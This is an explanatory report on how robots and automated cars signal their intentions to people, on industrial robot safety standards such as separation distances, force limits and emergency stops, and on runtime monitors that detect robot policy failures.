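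The study had no comparison with an ordinary car, and students in Silicon Valley may be unusually relaxed about driverless technology. Li, Currano and colleagues repeated the method with 130 people in the Netherlands. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, they report that pedestrians did change their behaviour around a hidden-driver car. Groups looked at it for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at a normal car for less time.

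Without stickers, many people don't notice that the driver is missing. Lee and Domeyer describe a test in which only 30% of cyclists mentioned the missing driver before the experimenters asked. In another, only 18.7% of pedestrians and cyclists correctly identified an apparently automated car. They set off sooner in front of it than in front of an ordinary car, and turned to look at it more often.

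People say they need something rather different. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a study in which pedestrians saw someone in the driver's position who was not driving. Many said they would not cross in front of a driverless car because nobody could confirm having seen them.

### A face on the bonnet

To see whether a display could give that confirmation, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, sent a Nissan with a hidden driver around the University of Nottingham campus. The car showed one of three displays or none. The first was a face that scanned the road with its eyes, then looked towards a waiting pedestrian and smiled, with "I am giving way" in a speech bubble. The second was a sign on the bonnet with a picture of a car and "giving way". The third was a strip of light above the windscreen, on which a bright spot moved from side to side like an eye and blinked when the car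 was giving way.

People understood words much better than the blinking light. Of the 23 survey respondents who judged the face, 15 found it clear, and 14 of 23 found the sign clear. But 15 of 18 found the blinking light unclear, and only five trusted it. Nobody had taught them what the blink meant. People can learn an arbitrary code, as they do with traffic lights, but they learn that one because every traffic light uses it.

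The displays had little influence on whether people crossed. Large and colleagues analysed video of 520 pedestrians, and all but four walked in front of the car. Among the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 had not noticed a display before deciding, and 10 said it had influenced them. When asked for the most important piece of information, 40% named the car's speed, 29% its distance and 16% the display.

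Pedestrians looked longer when the car displayed a face, averaging 2.9 seconds against 1.9 with no display. They also took longer to cross, 8.5 seconds instead of 7.6. Large and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, since some pedestrians stopped to take photographs. It would still be a disadvantage on a busy road, where a pedestrian looking at a display on a car's bonnet isn't watching the next lane.

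The car in the experiment always gave way, so the experiment could not show whether a display helps people tell a car that will stop from one that won't. Three of the four crossing places were zebra crossings, where people already expect cars to stop.

### When the message and the movement disagree

In a virtual-reality experiment that Lee and Domeyer summarise, people started crossing earliest, and felt safest, when an automated vehicle displayed that it was yielding. But when a vehicle displayed this message and did not yield, 3 of 31 people crossed unsafely. Nobody did so when the vehicle had no display, or one that showed only that it was automated. With so few people, the true share who would cross unsafely could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%, and the difference from the other two conditions could be chance.

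A lamp that comes on when a self-driving car's planner triggers a stop could let a pedestrian know a second or two sooner that the car is stopping. Suppose a car approaches at 30 kilometres an hour and starts to brake steadily 25 metres away, so that it will stop just in front of the pedestrian. After one second, it is only about 70 centimetres behind where it would have been without braking, which is hard to see from the front. After two seconds, the difference is 2.8 metres and the car has lost a third of its speed, so the braking is easier to notice.

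After that, the car's movement conveys the same thing more reliably. A car can display "giving way" and keep going, but if it has stopped, the pedestrian can cross until it starts again, whatever the display shows. A car can also make its intention clear sooner by braking earlier than it has to. But very small changes in speed may not be enough. Lee and Domeyer describe a driving-simulator experiment in which brief decelerations meant to signal an automated car's intention had no detectable effect on other drivers.

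Lights and sounds without words are easy to misinterpret. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier test in which people rated the same signal, a pulsing light with a fast sound, as the best way to convey both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving". Someone who confused the two messages could step out just as the machine started moving.

When several pedestrians are present, even a clear message may reach the wrong person. The Nottingham face looked to each side in turn if people were waiting on both. Someone arriving late could see "I am giving way" and not know whether the car had detected them or only the person opposite. The display also gives no information about other traffic. If the taxi in the San Francisco crash had displayed "please cross", it would have directed the pedestrian towards the Nissan in the next lane.

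### Standards and real vehicles

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has issued guidance that addresses some of these problems. According to Lee and Domeyer, its 2018 and 2025 documents recommend that a display should match the vehicle's motion, should not advise people what to do, and should have no more than about three messages. The documents don't cover whether vehicles need such displays, which Lee and Domeyer consider still unclear after a decade of research.

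Blue-green is the leading candidate for the colour, since red, amber and blue lamps already have other meanings on the road. Large and colleagues used it because an ISO standard then under review recommended it. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz obtained approval in California and Nevada for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself. The lamps don't show whether the car has detected anyone or is about to stop, which a pedestrian would also want to know.

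Companies have also tried displays that give more information. Driving Vision News, a trade publication, describes vans from the now-defunct start-up Drive.ai with screens that showed "Waiting for you to cross", and a light bar that Ford tested on a car's roof in 2019.

### Before, during and after

A spoken warning can convey more than a lamp, but it takes time. At an ordinary speed of two and a half words a second, "Stand back, I am about to kick" takes almost three seconds to say. The author of a scripted martial arts routine could easily include that warning, because the kick is stored in the file. The software cannot announce a kick caused by a fault, because it has no record of that kick in advance.

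A status report describes what the robot is doing or why it has stopped. Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, describe earlier work in which a robot shook or turned its head, or pointed, to show that it could not reach an object it was supposed to hand over. People preferred an immediate explanation. But Belkaid, in *Explanation through behavior*, points out that a robot that described every step of its processing would overwhelm users with useless information.

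A robot can make its strange behaviour seem more reasonable by explaining it afterwards. Stange and colleagues cite their own group's experiments, in which people who watched a robot found its behaviour more understandable and more desirable when it explained itself. For undesirable behaviour, explaining afterwards worked better than explaining beforehand. These results are opinions, though, and an explanation may leave people more satisfied with a robot without making them any better able to fix it. It could even delay a repair by making a fault seem reasonable.

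An explanation helps an untrained person fix a problem only if it names a cause that the person can change. A robot that says "I could not pick up the cup" only repeats what everyone has seen. If it adds that the light is too bright for its camera, someone can close the blinds. A report can also reveal an error without explaining it. Pepper's list of the objects on a shelf could show that it had missed the glue bottle, but not that its camera image was overexposed.

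### Plausible and false

Stange and colleagues designed a Pepper robot whose explanations come from the same records that produce its behaviour. Its software stores numerical values for "needs", such as social contact, certainty and energy, and links each need to certain strategies. If someone enters the room, the need for contact may lead the robot to approach. When the person asks why, the software traces the decision back to that need and states it. In a laboratory evaluation, the prototype could explain its behaviour on request.

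This works because the designers divided the robot's decisions into categories that people can understand. A learned policy has no such categories to base an explanation on. Developers can instead use a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, to write the explanation, but the text will be fluent whether or not the model has any information about what caused the robot's behaviour.

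Suppose a robot arm drops a cup because a force sensor in its gripper is faulty. If the language model receives only a note that the arm lifted the cup and then lost it, it may write that the cup was slippery. That is a sensible guess, since cups often are. If slippery cups account for 80 of every 100 drops and a faulty sensor for the other 20, a model that always gives that explanation will be right 80% of the time but wrong every time the robot needs a repair.

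Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, warn that language models can invent facts and that their explanations may not reflect the reasoning that led to a decision. An explanation can mislead even if the same model chose the action, because the model writes the explanation as a new piece of text. Their position paper relies on earlier research, so it doesn't establish how often robots mislead people in this way. Misleading explanations could cause harm, since people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot that explained its directions.

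An explanation can also match the software's reasoning exactly and still be false. An explanation based on the Cruise taxi's records would have been that it was pulling over after a side impact, but the woman was underneath it.

### Signals that fail with the robot

Belkaid argues that a robot's gestures and expressions should come from its internal processes. In most experiments, a hidden operator triggers them or a programmer scripts them in advance, so a robot can nod as if paying attention while its camera is off. People respond even to meaningless signals. When Belkaid and colleagues had people play a strategy game against the humanoid robot iCub, the robot's gaze affected how quickly they chose their moves, even though the gaze had nothing to do with the game.

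Connecting a signal to the robot's internal state solves that problem, but the signal is then wrong whenever the internal state is wrong. Epi could not detect whether it was holding a ball, so if it had announced its moves in noughts and crosses, it would have reported placing balls that it had dropped. A car can't display a warning to a pedestrian its software hasn't detected, and if it is stopping for somebody else, the undetected pedestrian may also see its "giving way" signal.

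A message that agrees with the robot's movement may be weaker evidence than it seems. If one program controls both the brakes and the display, a wrong decision to drive on affects both. The message and the movement provide separate evidence only when they depend on different parts of the machine.

An engineer could make a lamp more independent by connecting it to a sensor that measures how fast the car is slowing down. The lamp would then stay off if the planner decided to stop but the brakes failed. However, it could no longer come on before the car had begun to slow.

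A robot's screen may keep showing its last message, such as "giving way", after the software that sent it has crashed. A small separate circuit can prevent this by blanking the screen unless the computer sends a new signal every tenth of a second. But the circuit can't detect a false message from a computer that is still running, and pedestrians might not realise that a blank screen means a fault.

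## How are people protected from movements nobody predicted?

A blank screen can warn a pedestrian that something is wrong with a robot, but it doesn't stop the robot. Factories have long used safeguards that protect people even when nobody knows what a machine will do next. Engineers who install them plan for the worst movement the robot could make, whatever its cause. A steel fence around a welding arm keeps people away just as well when a faulty elbow sensor makes the arm flail.

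The main rules for these safeguards are in ISO 10218, a standard for industrial robots that ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for companies that install them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new edition with the one from 2011. Neither part applies to robots that serve the public, and Part 2 also excludes household products and any place open to the public (ISO, 2025). A restaurant could borrow the methods, but they were designed with working adults in mind, not diners or children.

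### Fences and gates

A fence protects people only if they are outside it while the robot moves. Workers sometimes have to go in to load parts or make repairs, so the gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because somebody may still be inside. A worker has to press a separate reset button, ideally from a spot where they can see the whole enclosure.

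People bypass interlocks because interlocks slow them down. Someone who has to clear a jam twenty times a shift may tape a spare magnet to the gate switch so the robot keeps running with the gate open. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition includes guidance on designing loading stations to prevent this. It also requires installers to assess the risk of cyberattacks, since an intruder on the network could switch off a safety function.

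Some entrances have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when something interrupts them. The control system may briefly ignore the beams to let a pallet through, and a person who walks in beside the pallet can go undetected.

At the show in Xinjiang, a solid barrier beyond the reach of the robot's leg would have prevented the kick, whether the cause was a script, an operator or a fault. But a walking robot can move towards its audience, as one did at the lantern festival in Taishan, so the barrier has to stop the robot as well as the people.

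### Slowing down when someone comes near

A robot can also work without a fence if it slows down or stops when people approach, a method known as speed and separation monitoring. In the robot cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm moves at its normal speed when both are empty and stops when someone enters the inner one. In between, the software multiplies the normal speed by

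*s* = (*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀),

where *d* is the distance to the nearest person, *d*₀ is the edge of the protective field and *d*₁ is the edge of the warning field. If the fields end at 1.2 and 2.2 metres, a person 1.7 metres away halves the robot's speed.

This works only if the scanner detects the person. A horizontal scanner covers a flat slice of the room, so it can miss someone behind a trolley or an arm that reaches over the slice. Large fields also cause many unnecessary stops, which gives staff a reason to shrink the fields. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes redrawing the fields from records of where people stand. That could save space and time, but people may well not be in their usual places when something goes wrong.

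### How far away is far enough?

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. A 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, gave a calculation for this distance, and Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO has moved it into a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms:

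*S* = *v*\_h(*T*\_r + *T*\_s) + *v*\_r*T*\_r + *S*\_s + *C* + *Z*\_d + *Z*\_r.

The person approaches at speed *v*\_h for as long as the robot takes to react, *T*\_r, and to stop, *T*\_s. The robot approaches at speed *v*\_r until it reacts, then travels a further distance *S*\_s while stopping. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it. *Z*\_d and *Z*\_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

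The table shows an example with invented values. A person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's movement before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
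| Robot's stopping distance | | 0.15 |
| Allowances for sensor reach and measurement error | | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the robot both keep moving.

Engineers can also turn the calculation round and ask how fast the robot may move when a person is a given distance away, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. For a robot that brakes steadily with deceleration *a*, and with all the allowances combined in *C*, the answer is

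*v*\_max = √(*v*\_h² + (*aT*\_r)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *aT*\_r − *v*\_h.

In the illustration, *a* is 3.33 metres per second squared. The robot may move at 1 metre a second when the person is 1.19 metres away, but at only about 0.52 metres a second when they are 0.8 metres away. It must have stopped by the time they are 0.46 metres away.

### When the assumptions stop being true

The speed of 1.6 metres a second is a standard value for walking. ISO 13855 (ISO, 2010), the standard on where to place safeguards, does not cover running, jumping or falling. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 still refers to the 2010 version. If a child ran towards the robot in the illustration at 3 metres a second, the distance would have to be 1.75 metres.

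Designers can also assume that people approach at a lower speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes a maximum of 0.8 metres a second because of the size of the workspace. Using the standard walking speed would add 18 centimetres to the required distance.

The robot's performance changes too, as its parts heat up and wear, its load varies, or dirt collects on a sensor. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through an example in which the required distance starts at 1.90 metres. It rises to about 2.86 metres when the braking weakens, the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, and the sensing error grows by 10 centimetres. Weaker braking accounts for 70 centimetres of the increase, because the robot travels further and the person has more time to walk. Someone standing 2 metres away would then be 86 centimetres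 too close, although the original figure would suggest they had 10 centimetres to spare.

People can move some safeguards too close to the hazard. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 (ISO, 2024) does not apply to safeguards that can be moved this way without tools. Rope barriers on loose posts have this weakness at public shows, where spectators can push them forward to get a better view.

### Limits on force and pressure

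If people and robots have to touch, the installer can limit how hard the contact is. Hartmann and colleagues describe an annex to ISO 10218-2 with force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The standard distinguishes between a brief impact, when the body part can then move away, and clamping, when it is trapped.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The body region acts like a spring of stiffness *k* and may experience a force of at most *F*. If *m*\_r and *m*\_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region, the highest permitted speed is

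*v*\_max = *F* / √(μ*k*), where μ = *m*\_r*m*\_h / (*m*\_r + *m*\_h).

Suppose, with invented values, that the force limit is 200 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 2.5 for the body part. The robot may move at up to 0.63 metres a second. If the body part is against a wall and can't recoil, it behaves as though it were extremely heavy, and the speed limit falls to 0.28 metres a second. Neither figure accounts for a motor that keeps pushing after the impact.

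The shape of the tool matters as much as the force. A push of 50 newtons through a 10-square-centimetre pad produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. Through a tip of one square millimetre, the same push produces 5,000. The 2025 edition defines a class of small, weak robots whose arms weigh up to 10 kilograms, exert up to 50 newtons and move at up to 250 millimetres a second. These robots' safety functions may be less reliable than those of larger robots, but even a robot in this class could injure someone if it held a knife.

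A different tool or a heavier load can make contact with a robot unsafe. For this reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in the standard and treats safe contact as a property of the whole installation. Installers must measure the forces and pressures of contact, and assess contact with the face and head separately. Hartmann and colleagues expect fences or distance monitoring will often remain the better choice for fast work.

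### Emergency stops

An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine at once, but it works only if somebody reaches it in time. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) surrounded a humanoid with a light curtain that responds in 11 milliseconds. They rely mainly on the curtain and the layout of the workplace, following the usual rule that an emergency stop is a supplementary measure.

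Engineers classify stops by whether and when the motors lose power. In a Category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. In a Category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a halt and then lose power. In a Category 2 stop, the motors bring the machine to a halt and the power stays on.

A wireless stop control can fail if its battery is flat, it is out of range or it is paired with another robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 therefore has rules on pairing, detecting a lost signal and identifying which robot a wireless control operates. A stop command can also fail if it has to pass through software that has crashed, so a conventional emergency stop cuts the power through separate switches.

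Phones and tablets need particular care when they are used to control robots. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article by a German commission on workplace safety standards, explains that the draft revision required any portable control that can start a movement to have an emergency stop and a three-position enabling button. The robot can move only while the operator holds the button halfway down, and it stops if they let go or squeeze hard. A frightened person may do either, so stopping the robot doesn't require a deliberate decision. An ordinary phone app that can start a dance has no such button.

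### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid dangerous

When an industrial arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place without electricity or software, so engineers treat a machine without power as safe. A walking humanoid that loses power falls because it can no longer balance. Ding and colleagues call this difference the fail-passive gap.

A falling robot can hit someone much harder than the force limits allow. If a robot 1.8 metres tall, the height of Unitree's H1, toppled like a uniform rigid rod, its head would reach the floor at √(3*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the robot's height. That is about 7.3 metres a second, nearly 30 times the speed limit for the class of small, weak robots. A real humanoid bends, so this is only a rough estimate.

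Ding and colleagues tested another way to stop a robot. Their Unitree G1 carried small cubes around a workspace of about 3 by 1.5 metres, enclosed on most sides by a conveyor. When someone broke the light curtain across the open side or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a radio command to stand still. The robot could not resume until someone acknowledged the stop. It also stood still if it lost radio contact.

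The researchers cut the radio link in four different ways, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are too few to rule out a fall in roughly one stop out of five.

A balanced stop is slow because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down first, and braking too abruptly can topple it. Ding and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the robot comes to a standstill about 1.1 seconds after the beam is broken. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace. The estimate assumes a normal radio delay of 39 milliseconds, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. With that delay, the total is about 1.27 seconds, or 2.04 metres of walking. The gap closes faster if the robot is walking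 towards the person.

A standing robot is also safe only while its balance software works. For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a conventional emergency stop whose power switches have an estimated dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or one failure in about 690 million hours. The G1's balance software has no such figure, and the robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated, so they do not claim that the complete system meets the conventional stop's safety level. They tentatively compare the balanced halt to a Category 1 stop, but leave open whether the power eventually goes off. If it stays on, the halt is closer to Category 2.

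### Sitting down, catching the fall and keeping clear

A humanoid could lower itself before it loses power. The *Unitree H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, describes such an emergency stop. When the operator presses two buttons together on the remote control, the motors stop driving the joints but resist movement, and the robot sinks slowly to the ground. But they no longer balance the robot, so it could presumably tip over if it was leaning or in the middle of a kick.

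Seating the robot on a chair is more controlled but needs more preparation. The H1 steps backwards and sits down while a person supports it by a bracket on its back. The chair has to be wide and stable, and the later H1-2 model can't sit. This method is suitable for ending a demonstration but not for stopping a flailing robot.

A frame and rope can catch a falling robot without any software. MYBOTSHOP recommends using them when switching the H1 on and off, but a robot on a rope can't walk far. Ding and colleagues also mention research on bendable joints and on controlled falling, which aims to reduce the damage, but neither helps much if the robot lands on a child.

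The simplest protection is to keep people further away than the robot can fall. That distance is at least the robot's height, plus the reach of any raised arm and the steps it may take while trying to recover. AgiBot requires a one-metre gap around a performing X2, but the robot is taller than that and could hit someone standing one metre away if it fell without bending. When a robot walks around, the organisers have to measure from the edge of the area it can reach.

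This kind of barrier also protects people when a robot falls without anyone triggering it. According to MYBOTSHOP, the H1 falls if either of its two batteries runs out, and operators have to watch both.

### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for balancing robots used in industry. Existing standards are not enough, according to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, a standard for service robots, does not apply to industry.

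The new standard will cover robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing wheeled robots. ISO had a working draft in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed the project as a committee draft and consultation had begun, so a public review and a final vote were still to come. DIN, the German standards body, began a project to adopt the standard in March 2026. A planned second part will cover installing these robots.

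The draft would not have applied to the shows in Xinjiang or Cupertino, because it covers only workplaces that are closed to the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. For other settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

### A stop control for untrained staff

MYBOTSHOP warns that people unfamiliar with robotics should not operate the H1. But a restaurant or museum that uses a humanoid will rely on waiters or guides to stop it, as the staff in Cupertino had to.

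People must be able to reach the stop button without going near the robot's limbs. They can't safely reach a button on its back if the arms are swinging. A button on the wall is easy to find but may be far away. Someone four metres from it needs 2.5 seconds to reach it at a walking pace, plus the time it takes to notice the danger. A remote worn by a member of staff avoids the walk, provided that person is in the room and has checked the battery. A venue could sensibly use both a wall button and a remote.

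People have to recognise the emergency stop and be able to use it in one movement. A large red button on a yellow background is familiar from other machines. Pressing two or three buttons together, or opening an app and confirming on a second screen, is hard for anyone who has not memorised the sequence. But the extra steps prevent accidental stops, which could make a humanoid fall. A cover that lifts easily might be a better compromise, because it is obvious how to use it.

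Staff need to know what the robot will do after they press the stop button. If it stands still, they can lead people away. If it sinks to the floor, they should clear the space before pressing the button when there is time, and should not try to hold the robot up. The manager should name one person to watch the robot during each performance. Otherwise employees may hesitate, like the woman who asked the researcher whether she should help Epi.

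Research concentrates on protections built into the robot. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety. The main trends were collision avoidance, joints that yield under force, and control software that copes with broken parts and falls. Fewer studies addressed cybersecurity, standards, or ethical and social questions, and Sárosi found that researchers were slow to adopt the key safety standards.

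A restaurant could test whether its waiters can stop the robot in time by asking each new employee, without warning, to stop it during a rehearsal, and timing them. The restaurant wouldn't learn this by improving the robot's joints and software.

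## Can a robot detect that it is about to fail?

A waiter can stop a restaurant robot only after noticing that something is wrong. Software inside the robot, called a runtime monitor, could react sooner because it can check the robot's commands and measurements many times a second. The simplest monitors compare a few numbers with fixed limits and need no information about the robot's task. Newer ones estimate whether a neural network is getting its task wrong, which is much harder.

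### Fixed limits

A monitor can read the speed, torque and angle of every joint in each control cycle, then reduce the command or stop the robot if any value exceeds its limit. In the example of the robot hanging from a crane, a monitor with a torque limit of 60 N·m would have intervened after one second.

A limit on position has to allow for braking. If a joint is at angle *q* and turning at speed ω, and can slow down at a rate *a*, the monitor has to act as soon as

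*q* + ω²/2*a* ≥ *q*\_max,

where *q*\_max is the furthest safe angle. An elbow that turns at 2 radians a second and slows by 10 radians per second squared needs another 0.2 radian to stop, about 11 degrees. A monitor that waited for the elbow to reach the limit would be too late.

Safety checks on a robot's joint angles can fail when a sensor breaks. For example, an elbow sensor stuck at 30 degrees always reports a safe angle. Engineers can fit a second sensor and compare the two, or check how far the measured angle lags behind the commanded one. The lag also grows when somebody grabs the robot's forearm, but the robot should probably stop then too.

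A simple check of this sort, which compared wheel movements, ended the dragging in San Francisco. It worked about four seconds after the Cruise taxi had set off again, so it limited the harm without preventing it.

Fixed limits have to be loose. A knee limit that lets a humanoid climb stairs probably also lets it kick hard, and an arm that reaches smoothly for the wrong tin stays within every limit.

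### Filters that change a command

A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors. It changes each command as little as possible while keeping the robot within a set of states that engineers have defined as safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a method of this kind with cars in mind. It describes the safe set by a function *h*, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. If *x* is the robot's state and *u* the command, the filter allows only commands that meet the control barrier condition,

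ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α *h*(*x*).

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition limits how quickly the robot can use up its safety margin. The robot may approach the edge quickly while it is far away and *h* is large, but at the edge *h* is zero and may not fall any further, so the robot can't cross it.

Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least half a metre from a table. If *h* is its distance from the table minus 0.5, and α = 2 per second, the filter lets it approach at no more than 2*h* metres a second. That allows 1 metre a second from a metre away, but only 0.2 from 60 centimetres. If the controller keeps commanding 0.8 metres a second, the filter does nothing until the table is 90 centimetres away, then slows the robot more and more. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. *Tunable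 Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this adjustable behaviour with older filters that typically intervene only at the edge of the safe region.

The example assumes that the command sets the robot's speed directly. Motors actually produce forces, which change the speed first and then the distance, so ḣ may not depend on the command at all. In that case, checking the condition doesn't distinguish good commands from bad ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction to these filters, refers readers to extended versions of the condition for such cases.

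Sometimes a robot has no safe command available. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies filters whose safety rules conflict with what the motors can do. A robot moving at 2 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 centimetres to stop. If a child steps out 30 centimetres in front of it, the filter has no safe command to choose.

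The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. Wabersich and colleagues' filter keeps a machine within its limits only if outside disturbances stay below an assumed size, which a shove from a guest might exceed. The filter also needs the table's position to calculate *h*, so it would not protect a dancing robot that has no sensor to detect tables.

### Signs that a learned policy is failing

A robot arm can stay within all its operating limits and still close its gripper a centimetre short of a cup. To catch such failures, researchers build detectors that calculate a warning score throughout a run and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The score can be based on the robot's inputs, its planned movements or the activity inside its neural network.

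Monitoring a robot's inputs can help predict failure because policies fail more often in unfamiliar situations. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on successful runs, because nobody can list every way a robot might fail. Their most consistent detector uses a network that learns to turn the camera and joint data from successful runs into random noise of a standard size. Data from an unfamiliar scene tend to produce a larger output, so the detector uses the output's squared size as its warning score. But a policy may still succeed in an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a new tablecloth.

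Disagreement between a robot's planned movements can be a sign that it is about to fail. Many learned policies plan a short stretch of movement, carry out part of it and then plan again, so successive plans overlap and can be compared. If one plan takes the arm to the left of a post and the next takes it to the right, the arm may hit the post. These policies also choose partly at random among plausible movements, so a detector can sample several plans and measure how much they disagree. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the disagreement between successive plans and the size of the planned movements. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead compares a policy with a second, independently trained one.

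Disagreement among a robot's possible plans can be harmless, because it may be able to pass a post safely on either side. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the planned actions are also uncertain. A policy can also be consistently wrong, as when an arm keeps moving towards the wrong tin. Sentinel, a monitor described in the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether successive plans are consistent and also uses a vision-language model to answer questions about a video of the robot and judge whether the task is progressing.

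Finally, a detector can monitor the policy's internal activity, the numbers its network computes between the camera image and the motor command. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) found that in some simulated tests these numbers fell into a similar range whenever the robot was failing, even on different tasks. They trained a small network on both successful and failed runs to turn the numbers into a warning score. This network adds less than a millisecond to each calculation, whereas one detector that samples 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step in Xu and colleagues' tests.

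### How often are the detectors right?

Xu and colleagues tested their detectors on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat generous because the best detector was chosen after the results of each test were known. Alarms often coincided with something visible, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper, so they could come too late to prevent the mistake.

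Gu and colleagues used a real Franka arm on 13 tasks, including closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They trained the detector on ten tasks and held back three. On those ten tasks it distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. On the three new tasks the AUC fell to 0.64, which was still higher than that of every other detector they tried.

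In one simulated test, the same detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the detector may have been recognising difficult starting positions. The simulator also ends a successful run early but lets a failed one continue to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing runs over equal lengths of time.

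In *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), one network scores the current camera image for signs of failure. A second network predicts what the situation will look like after the movement the policy has just planned, and the system scores that prediction in the same way. Either score can raise the alarm, so a bad movement could trigger it before the robot makes that movement. The table compares this system with four others on the same recorded runs of a real robot. The times include the 67 milliseconds that the policy itself needs.

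| Signal | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between successive plans | 61% | 72% | 55% | 224 ms |
| Unfamiliar input | 65% | 89% | 63% | 77 ms |
| Unfamiliar input and uncertain actions together | 51% | 76% | 80% | 225 ms |
| Internal activity | 69% | 89% | 68% | 67 ms |
| Current image and predicted result | 71% | 90% | 80% | 81 ms |

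The percentages are balanced accuracies. Liu and colleagues' own system came first or tied for first on every task, but its lead was small on two of them. The other detectors' ranking changed from task to task, and the detector that requires both signs was no better than guessing on the cloth task. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the balance between missed failures and false alarms, which matters in practice. A score of 80% could mean catching 95% of failures with false alarms in 35% of successful runs, or catching 65% with false alarms in 5%.

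A more recent detector also gives some information about the cause of a failure. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break a policy's internal activity into separate features and label those that reliably accompany a recorded fact, such as "gripper near the bowl". If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the "gripper near the bowl" feature is not, the monitor can report that the policy commanded the gripper to close too early.

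In simulation, this monitor caught 99% of the failures of the policy π0.5, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. Results were much weaker on a real arm that put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best monitor the team specified in advance caught 8 of 11 failures and gave one false alarm in 8 successful runs. With so few runs, the true detection rate could be from about 43% to 90%, and the false alarm rate from 2% to 47%. The team's main monitors did not reliably do better than chance on the robot.

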